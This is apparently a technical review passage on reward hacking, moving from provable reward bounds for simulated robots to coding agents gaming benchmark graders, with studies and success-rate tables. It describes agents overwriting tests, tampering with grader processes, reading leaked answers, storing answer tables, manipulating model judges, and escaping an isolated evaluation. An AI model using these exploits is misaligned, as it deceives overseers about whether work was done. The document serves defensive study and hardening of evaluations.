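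In *CLSE*, Majumdar, Saha and colleagues combined symbolic execution of a C controller with linear equations for the plant, the physical system it controls. Their tool covers every starting state in a chosen set, up to a time limit. They tested it on a controller with about 50 lines of code and two paths, and on a cruise control with about 200 lines and 24 paths. If every path were possible at every step, ten steps of the cruise control would allow 24¹⁰ sequences, or about 6 × 10¹³. The smaller system soon settled into a single path, so longer runs added no new sequences. They still name the growing number of paths as the method's main weakness.

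A proof can cover unlimited time if it finds a region that the whole system never leaves. Feron and Alegre (2008), in *Control software analysis, Part II Closed-loop properties*, did this for a small mechanical system and its controller, which together have four state variables. They found a function

$$V(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

that never increases while V(x) ≤ 1. Here x lists the four variables and P is a fixed table of numbers. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, so the system can never leave it. They then worked through the controller and plant code to show how each line preserves this property.

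Feron and Alegre's controller clips its sensor reading y to between −1 and 1, which helps to bound the controller's own variables but makes the proof for the whole system harder. They handle the clipping by using the fact that, for readings between −5 and 5, the clipped value lies between 0.2y and y. For example, a reading of 4 is clipped to 1, which is between 0.8 and 4. A reading of 6 is also clipped to 1, but 0.2y is then 1.2, so the bound fails. The proof therefore covers only a limited set of starting states, and it assumes exact arithmetic. *Closed loop analysis of control command software* describes an extension that finds such sets of states automatically and accounts for rounding, again for linear systems with clipping.

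All of this work analysed controllers rather than reward code. To audit a reward, an engineer would replace the controller with every action the agent may take. If the model gave the block ordinary walls, this would prove that its reward cannot exceed 5.

The simulator's faulty walls break that limit. An agent can defeat the method wherever the model and the simulator differ, and some differences would be hard to guess. According to the Farama Foundation, the left foot of one Gymnasium robot used to have a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Anyone writing a simplified model would probably have assumed the feet were the same.

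The engineer can reduce this risk by comparing the simulator with the model during training. After each step, a short check tests whether the model allows the new state, and stops the run if it doesn't. Every step before the first mismatch then obeys the proved bound, and the first rebound at 45 m/s would stop the run and show the engineer that the fault is at the wall. This requires one extra calculation per step and no analysis of the engine's code. However, if the model is so loose that it allows the glitch, the check won't detect it.

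### Ranges learned from observed runs

If nobody can write a suitable model, an engineer can record some episodes and note which conditions always held. Warnings about reward values that occur only outside the observed ranges then look like false alarms. The engineer is assuming that the agent will stay within those ranges, but training gives it an incentive to leave them.

Suppose the engineer records the block while it pushes fully left or fully right at random. Its speed is typically about 0.35 m/s, and it would probably never exceed 2 m/s in 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. "The speed stays below 2 m/s" therefore looks like an invariant, but an agent that pushes steadily in one direction breaks it after 51 steps. Since ordinary driving can break the condition, a violation doesn't show whether the agent has found a glitch. If the engineer had used the condition to dismiss alarms about higher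 speeds, they would also have dismissed the alarm about the wall's glitch.

A similar problem affects the reward itself. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a reward because it matches what they want under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which they call the *base policy*. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, the reward that the agent trains on. Their definition requires a positive correlation between the two over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

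$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde J_{\text{base}}}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J_{\text{base}}}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here J_base and J̃_base are the average true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation does not limit how much the two rewards can differ in states the base policy never visits, and it can remain high despite a large difference in a state that policy rarely visits.

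For example, suppose that a base policy spends its time in three kinds of state:

| State | Share of the base policy's steps | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow driving | 49.995% | 0 | 0 |
| Fast driving | 49.995% | 1 | 1 |
| Glitch | 0.01% | −10 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.92, so the proxy looks excellent. A record of 10,000 independent steps has a 37 percent chance of containing no glitch. But an agent that learns to stay in the glitch raises its proxy reward from about 0.5 to 10 and lowers its true reward from about 0.5 to −10.

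Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much true reward a new policy π must gain if it stays close to the base policy:

$$\frac{J_\pi - J_{\text{base}}}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J_\pi - \tilde J_{\text{base}}}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have shifted from those of the base policy. For each state and action, the calculation squares the new share of visits and divides it by the old share. χ² is the sum of these results minus 1. If the agent in the example drives fast 80 percent of the time and leaves the glitch's share unchanged, χ² is 0.36. The formula then guarantees a gain of at least 0.20 in true reward, and the actual gain is 0.30. If the agent always stays in the glitch, χ² is 9,999 and the formula does not guarantee any gain.

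The theorem doesn't cover policies that visit anything the base policy never visits, so it can't help with a glitch that only the trained agent can reach, unless something else keeps the agent away from it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. Three are the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues used. In the fourth, a chatbot trains on scores from a small reward model, while a larger reward model supplies the true reward. In the fifth, a robot is meant to water tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Before optimisation, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in all five. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

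| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty based on χ² | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

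Training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse than the base policy's in every environment, and the penalty made it better. This is strong evidence that shifts in behaviour caused much of the damage. But the results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do that.

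Limiting changes in the agent's actions is not always enough. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range, because the small differences added up over time. Penalizing changes in actions did not produce a better policy than the base policy there, but penalizing changes in how often the agent reached particular states and took particular actions in them did.

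These penalties also rely on a learned estimate. The χ² in the table comes from a neural network trained to tell the new policy's visits from the base policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with this penalty still visited some states and actions outside the base policy's experience. In theory, the penalty there should have been arbitrarily large, but the network had received too little training to recognise these visits. Training the network more reduced them considerably.

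Liu and colleagues also developed a method designed for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and it did better than the earlier method in those worst cases. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in unvisited states, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. When a policy visited such states, they left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported the share of visits to such states separately. Their network detected no such visits in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, but they warn that it may have missed them.

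### Searching for states that score too well

Before the real training begins, an engineer can also train an *adversary*, an agent rewarded for reaching whatever the engineer hopes is impossible. For the block, that might be a step longer than 0.05 metres. If the adversary finds such a step, the engineer can confirm that the step is reachable by replaying the actions that led to it.

What the adversary learns to do depends on its reward. If rewarded for distance to the right, it will learn to drive to the right-hand end and stay there. Rewarding its single longest step gives it a reason to hit a wall hard and then look for a better rebound. The engineer could also reward it for disagreements between the simulator and a simplified model, or for raising the block's reward before the cap applies.

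The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this kind of search finds more exploits than watching a base policy does. The policies that hacked the proxy usually did so through states and actions that the base policy was very unlikely to reach. But the real agent may still find an exploit that the adversary missed if it trains for longer, uses a larger network or explores differently.

Random sampling gives a guarantee with a number attached. Suppose an engineer runs N independent episodes with a fixed policy and notes the largest reward for any step. Let ε be the largest acceptable probability that a new episode exceeds this value. The engineer can be confident of meeting this limit, with a chance of error of at most δ, if

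$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$$

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, this takes 13,809 episodes. The number is the same for the sliding block and Half Cheetah because the calculation doesn't depend on the simulator's complexity. Sampling is therefore possible where closed-loop analysis is far too slow.

Like any test of a fixed policy, this covers only the policy that produced the episodes. If that policy pushes at random, the engineer could run all 13,809 episodes without seeing the wall's glitch. Sampling thousands of random policies wouldn't help much either if the policies that training produces are very rare among random ones.

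Treating each complete training run as one sample is more informative but takes much more computation. If 20 runs with different random seeds produce no hack, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of such runs would produce one. Lowering that figure to 1 percent takes 299 runs without a hack. The result applies only to runs with the same learning algorithm, network size and training length, and only to hacks that the engineer would recognise.

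The samples also have to be new. If the engineer finds a problem in some episodes, changes the policy and then counts the same episodes as evidence that the new policy is safe, the calculation no longer applies. Fresh episodes run with the finished policy would support a guarantee about that policy in that simulator.

In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish probabilistic methods of this general kind from methods that give hard guarantees. Some probabilistic methods start with a small set of states believed to be safe and extend it as the agent gains experience. These methods are useful when nobody can put firm limits on the errors in a model, but they sometimes fail to detect an unsafe action.

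### When the simulator changes

Earlier checks may need repeating after an update to a simulator such as MuJoCo. The Ant robot's reward includes a penalty for contact forces. Users reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* on GitHub that these forces were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0, so the same environment gave different rewards than before. For experiments that need contact forces, the Farama Foundation's documentation recommends an older version of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. Version 5 of the environments calculates the penalty correctly.

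An upper bound based only on the penalty never being negative would still have held after the update. A simplified model with realistic contact forces would no longer have matched the simulator. Ranges learned before the update would not have flagged the bug, because zero was already a normal value for a foot in the air. Ranges learned after the update would have contained only zero, so they would have flagged the first footstep after someone fixed the bug.

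The table compares the four intermediate methods with the two extremes. Searching has two rows because an adversary and random sampling provide different evidence.

| Method | False alarms | Missed hacks | Cost | What to redo when the simulator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code alone | Often many | Exploits that depend on how the environment behaves | Low | Nothing for the bound, but any alarm dismissed as unreachable needs another look |
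| Preconditions enforced during training | Few, mainly when honest behaviour exceeds the limits | Hacks within the limits, and new ones that the rule creates | Low for simple limits, higher for action filters | Check the limits and any model behind a filter |
| Simplified model | Some, if the calculated sets are loose | Anything the model leaves out | High, with proofs so far only for small systems | Check that the model still fits, then repeat the proof if it doesn't |
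| Ranges learned from runs | Few at first, often many once training changes the behaviour | Hacks in unrecorded states, if the engineer assumes they are unreachable | Low to moderate | Record new runs, and do so after large policy changes too |
| Trained adversary | None about whether a state is reachable | Whatever the adversary fails to find | At least one extra training run | Replay known exploits and search again |
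| Random sampling | None about whether a state is reachable | Whatever the sampled policies rarely do | Thousands of episodes, or hundreds of training runs | Collect all samples again |
| Full closed-loop analysis | Some, if the calculated sets are loose | Hacks whose rewards look normal, unless someone states what the designer wanted | Far too high for most realistic simulators | Repeat the proof for every part that the change affects |

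## Does the distinction hold for language-model agents graded by software?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as commands, files and answers. In a typical coding task, it receives a bug description and a sandbox containing the faulty program, then submits a change to the code, called a patch. A grader runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Here the reward code is the grader, including its tests. The environment is everything the agent can read or change, such as files, running processes and any parts of the internet the sandbox lets it reach. A state is the full contents of the sandbox, and an action is usually one command.

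Under these definitions, tests that accept a wrong patch are a reward flaw, and a copy of the official fix left in the sandbox is an environment flaw. The distinction is harder to apply when the grader runs somewhere the agent can write files.

### When the grader is part of the state

Nothing Half Cheetah does with its legs can change the formula for its reward. A coding agent may be able to change its grader, because the grader is a set of files. Let s be the contents of the sandbox when grading starts, w(s) the submitted work, and g(s) the grader as it stands at that moment. The reward is

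$$r = \text{run}\big(g(s),\, w(s)\big)$$

If the agent can't alter the grader, g(s) is always the original program g₀, so analyzing g₀ alone covers every possible submission. If the agent can alter it, the reward code is part of the reachable state. An engineer might prove that g₀ never gives 1 to a patch that fails a test, but that proof would not apply to an altered grader.

Protecting the grader's files doesn't fully prevent tampering. A robot's action is over by the time its reward code runs, but a grader has to run the submitted program to test it. If both run in the same process, the program may be able to change the grader's memory or the results the grader is about to report.

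In games and robots, a hack counts as an environment flaw if it wouldn't work in an environment that behaved as intended. By that rule, tampering is an environment flaw, because the designers never meant the agent to control its grader. But if the grader reads the final score from a file the agent can write to, an engineer could either block access to the file or make the grader recompute the score. Again, the repair doesn't show whether the environment or the reward code is at fault.

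Isolated analysis suits these graders better than it suits simulated robots when the input is the file the agent submits. The agent can put any text in that file, so it can reach any strange submission that the analysis finds would earn full marks. As in the search for carbon structures, M_reach equals M_all, so the analysis raises no alarms about impossible inputs like the block's jump across its track. Alarms about anything other than the file's contents still depend on what the agent can do. For example, an alarm about a missing answer file depends on whether the agent can delete it.

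Leaked answers are a different problem, because they don't change which rewards are reachable. Suppose the correct answer is a six-digit number. An agent can always submit that number, so the largest reachable reward is 1 whether or not the answer is in the sandbox. But a random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts, while an agent that reads the answer succeeds every time. To catch the leak, a closed-loop analysis would have to track what the agent can read as well as the highest reachable reward. An engineer could test for a leak by changing only the hidden answer and checking whether anything the agent can observe before submitting also changes.

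### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of terms for benchmarks, the sets of tasks that measure what agents can do. A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the skill the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that a positive result from the grader indicates success. A reward flaw usually breaks outcome validity, and an environment flaw usually breaks task validity. The paper includes isolating agents from the correct answers under task validity.

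A review of ten popular benchmarks found that seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100 percent without doing the work. In KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout. Even without tampering, this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

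The two terms can overlap. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes some requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues first use this as an example of poor task validity, and later list it under failed checks of outcome validity. Under the rule for games and robots, it is a reward flaw, because doing nothing would earn the same reward in a perfect sandbox. An engineer could find it from the reward code alone by grading an untouched database.

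Task validity is also broader than the absence of environment flaws, because it covers faults that lower scores. In the desktop benchmark OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since the tasks were written. This understated one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

### Flaws that open a whole benchmark

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. BenchJack maps where the agent's data enters the grader, looks for eight classes of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. A working exploit therefore proves that the high score is reachable, although BenchJack has the advantage of reading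 the grader's code first.

The tool found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main flaw behind these results. The counts add up to 14 because four benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | 4 |
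| Grader relies on output that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Agent can get the correct answers | 2 |
| Grader runs code supplied by the agent | 2 |
| Weak text matching | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | 1 |
| Agent's answer can give instructions to a model acting as judge | 0 |
| Agent has unnecessary permissions | 0 |

Weak scoring was a factor in only two benchmarks, MLE-bench and WebArena, and both also leaked answers. In MLE-bench, a submission that crashed the scoring program received no score, and later code did not treat a missing score as a failure. In WebArena, some graders only checked whether the response contained the correct answer, so a response that listed many possible answers could pass. An analysis of the scoring code alone could have found either flaw by looking for incorrect submissions that pass.

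In the full list of 219 flaws, however, gaps in the scoring logic are among the most common classes, but each gap usually affects a single task. Failures to isolate the grader are rarer, but one such failure often affects every task.

BenchJack also uses *static rules*, which search the benchmark's code for known warning signs without running it. One rule looks for places where the grader might run the agent's text as a program. Others inspect the sandbox's setup or trace where the agent's data goes. Wang and colleagues use these rules only to help the auditing agent, because the rules cover logic errors and manipulation of a model judge poorly. A rule can detect that a grader runs outside code, but whether a test captures the meaning of a task depends on the task.

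Static rules can still catch crude reward flaws. *CUA-Gym* (2026) produces training tasks for agents that use computers. A language model writes the reward code, and a scan rejects certain patterns, such as giving credit unconditionally or giving credit because a file exists without looking at its contents. *SpecGuard* (2026) goes further by translating the task description and the tests into formal statements, so that a tool can prove a task is broken before any agent attempts it.

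Reading the code beforehand cannot show what happens in a particular run. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that agents typically do legitimate work first and exploit a flaw partway through, so neither a scan of the starting state nor a check of the final answer catches the exploit. The most common condition that allowed exploits was write access to files that help determine the score. Reviewers can see that access before a run, but they need detailed records from the run to tell whether an attempt affected the reward.

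To test whether repairs would last, Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark's code, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the number of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs that run the agent and the grader together, which a patch to the code cannot undo.

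On each of four better-isolated benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks fell below 10 percent after the cycle of attack and repair was repeated three times. It fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which means only that BenchJack found no more exploits there.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

If the tests are too weak, an agent can pass them without fixing the bug or tampering with anything. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a language model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the tests and then compared each passing patch with the official fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix.

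| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a safer estimate of wrong patches, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. The last row is closer to what an agent in training would face. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so these rates may not hold for the whole benchmark. The rates differ between attackers even though the tests were the same in every row, so the share of hackable tasks depends on how good the attacker is at finding weaknesses.

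Some of the patches returned the right result only for the exact values in the tests. One detected which test was calling it and changed its behaviour to suit. That patch is harder to classify, because the tests are too narrow and the submitted program also has access to more information about the grader than it needs.

Rajan also looked at 873 successful attempts from data used to train an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but another model reviewed them and judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. The same procedure gave 5.4 percent for a second set of training data and 2.3 percent for a third. These rates are much lower than the attackers' because the models that produced the data were trying to fix bugs. They measure how often weak tests rewarded a mistake and don't show what an agent trained against those tests might learn.

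Newer benchmarks still have weak tests. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan then found hacks for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, attackers succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks. Rajan also asked for direct attacks on its test runner, reward file and outputs. These failed on all but one task, where the attacker could disable part of a proof checker.

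A model used as a judge is another form of reward code. In *Gaia2* (2026), researchers trained an agent on search tasks with a grader that used such a judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which caused the judge to accept wrong ones. This was a reward flaw because the agent changed only its own answers, and the researchers fixed it by adding a check on answer style.

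An engineer can find flaws in some graders without having an agent attack them. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so the rest could be meaningless. An agent tried to cheat on four of these five tasks and failed on all four, so this test of the reward code found flaws that the agent had missed. Some of these flaws may be hard to exploit, since an agent would first need to produce much of the correct output.

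### Scoring rules that reward guessing

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found reward flaws that follow from the scoring formula itself. They trained groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments. In one environment, agents had to write a program that distinguishes valid cryptographic data from invalid data. The reward for each group of items was proportional to pq, where p is the share of valid items that the program accepts and q is the share of invalid items that it rejects.

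| Strategy | p | q | pq | p + q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin for each item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Classify everything correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The designers had protected the formula against constant answers but not against guessing. In a simulation, a program that guessed would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly working reference program. An engineer can verify from the formula alone that Youden's J, the expression in the last column, gives no credit on average for any strategy that ignores the data.

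In another environment, agents had to write a program that runs code in the WebAssembly format. A program that reported an error every time earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 runs ended with exactly that score. An engineer could not have found this flaw from the formula alone, because the flaw also depended on how many test cases expected an error. The engineer could still have found it without running an agent, by grading such a program.

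### Why the studies put the fault in different places

Wang and colleagues blame poor isolation in SWE-bench Verified, while Rajan finds weak tests in the same benchmark. Both can be right because their attackers work differently. BenchJack tries to get the highest score on as many tasks as possible, so it favours a single flaw that works on every task. Once it controls the test results, it does not need to study each task's tests. Rajan's attacker works on one task at a time, sees that task's tests, and answers with a patch. It has no sandbox to explore, so it mostly finds gaps in the tests.

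The total also depends on what is counted. One isolation failure that affects 500 tasks can be counted as one flaw, one hackable benchmark or 500 hackable tasks. Five hundred separate gaps in the tests would also make 500 tasks hackable, but an auditor would list 500 flaws.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, show how much the result depends on whether a study counts available shortcuts or used ones. Their method, HackDetect, examines records of completed runs. It asks whether the agent had access to a shortcut, whether it used the shortcut, and whether this raised the score. In AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, 24 had a shortcut:

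- In 11, it was in the evaluation pipeline, the software that runs and scores the work.
- In 8, the agent could read files or settings that should have been hidden.
- In 4, the answer was publicly available.
- In 1, the test data followed a predictable pattern.

Hidden state and the evaluation pipeline account for 19 of the 24 tasks, but that count includes tasks the agent solved honestly. In one, the expected result was in a readable file, and the agent wrote a genuine solution without using it.

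The evaluation pipeline group is also mixed. Some AutoLab graders timed a program several times on the same input, so the program could save its first answer and return it immediately in later trials. This trick would work even in a perfectly isolated sandbox, so the fault that allows it is a reward flaw. Other faults in the group let an agent change or bypass the grader.

Shao and colleagues counted 352 runs with misleading scores. Of these, 303 (86.1 percent) involved publicly available answers, and only 6 involved the evaluation pipeline. Most of the misleading runs come from a single science benchmark, in which agents found the research papers behind the questions and copied from them. The count of misleading runs is probably too low, because HackDetect missed 9 of 38 such cases in a hand-checked sample.

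In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without showing them the graders' code. The models hacked 409 tasks, or 22 percent. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments during training and repaired 114 of them. Of these, 60 had revealed some form of the correct answer or the hidden tests, most often in the feedback the agent received.

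The next table sorts these findings using the rule for games and robots. The numbers come from the studies, but the division into columns is new.

| Study and what it counts | Reward flaws | Environment flaws | Mixed or unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: benchmarks that fail a type of validity | About 7 of 10 (outcome validity) | About 7 of 10 (task validity) | Some flaws fit both types |
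| Wang and colleagues: benchmarks, by main flaws | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | The 2 benchmarks with reward flaws appear in both columns |
| Rajan: tasks that accept a patch unlike the official fix | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 | Not measured | |
| Shao and colleagues: AutoLab tasks with a shortcut, used or not | | 13 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Shao and colleagues: runs with misleading scores | | 346 of 352 | 6 of 352 |
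| Zarov and colleagues: repaired environments (categories overlap) | 16 rewarded constant answers; 11 had other faults in reward design | 60 revealed answers or tests; 14 let agents recover solutions in other ways | 15 let agents hand the work to existing software; 2 let them store answers in a table |
| Zeng and colleagues: tasks with a confirmed hack | | | 409 of 1,860 |

The columns can't be meaningfully added up because the rows count different things and some cover the same benchmarks. Environment flaws dominate in every study that looked for both kinds and separated them by cause, except the count by Zhu and colleagues. This differs from the roughly even split for games and robots, probably because a sandbox gives an agent general tools for reading and changing files, while a simulated robot can only move its joints. But the classification also raises the environment count, because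 it treats a grader's reliance on files the agent can change as an environment flaw. If those cases counted as faults in the grader, many entries in the table would move to the reward column.

### Isolating the grader and repairing its checks

Zeng and colleagues come closest to testing the two causes separately. They moved the grader into its own sandbox and copied the agent's work there, usually including the agent's whole working folder. Then one model attacked each task while another repaired the flaws the attacks exposed, for up to 15 rounds. They also tried the repairs without the separate sandbox. Finally, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the share of its attacks that succeeded.

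| Protection | Attacker has no help | Attacker has a list of known exploits | Attacker has read the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repairs only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation blocked most of the known exploits but hardly affected an attacker that had read the grader. Repairs without isolation didn't stop that attacker either. Combining isolation with repairs worked much better, which suggests that many of these tasks had several independent ways to cheat. There may be no single answer to whether the reward or the environment makes such a task hackable, because closing one route leaves another open.

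The repairing model could change both the reward and which files were copied into the grader's sandbox. When Zeng and colleagues removed the second option, the attacker that had read the grader succeeded 86.6 percent of the time instead of 63.1 percent. In one bug-fixing task, the first version of the separate sandbox copied the agent's whole project folder, so the agent could still replace the genuine tests. After the repairing model restricted the copy to one file, the grader still had to run the agent's code, which attacked software that the tests depended on while they were running.

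*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, largely restores the distinction between reward and environment. Its grader runs the agent's code under a user account that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and it stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. It also gives zero if the build fails or if fewer tests run than expected, so an agent gains nothing by preventing the tests from running. Under these conditions g(s) stays equal to g₀, and analyzing the grader alone is useful again.

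Even perfect isolation limits only what a submitted program can do, so the program can still contain stored answers. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the results for the public test programs and stored them in a table. The graders tried to detect this by renaming variables and changing the spacing, but the table still matched all 518 altered programs. The submission scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Changing the reward code to generate new test programs for each submission would fix this completely.

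Repairing a grader can also make it reject good work. When Zeng and colleagues accepted repairs without checking them against honest solutions, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 93.1 to 71.2 percent. With the checks, it fell only to 91.2 percent. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result wrongly rejected the official fix.

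A sandbox's isolation also has to be maintained. Zarov and colleagues removed the official fixes from the stored history of one group of coding tasks. In 24 of 66 runs audited later, the agent instead downloaded the fix or the project's current code from the internet. Those runs had an average reward of 0.58, and the others 0.05. The researchers then restricted which sites and pages each sandbox could reach. They report that many types of flaw first appeared in the agents' behaviour, not in code reviews. An analysis of the sandbox as designed may also be wrong about where the environment ends. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that escaped a supposedly isolated evaluation and broke into another company's systems.
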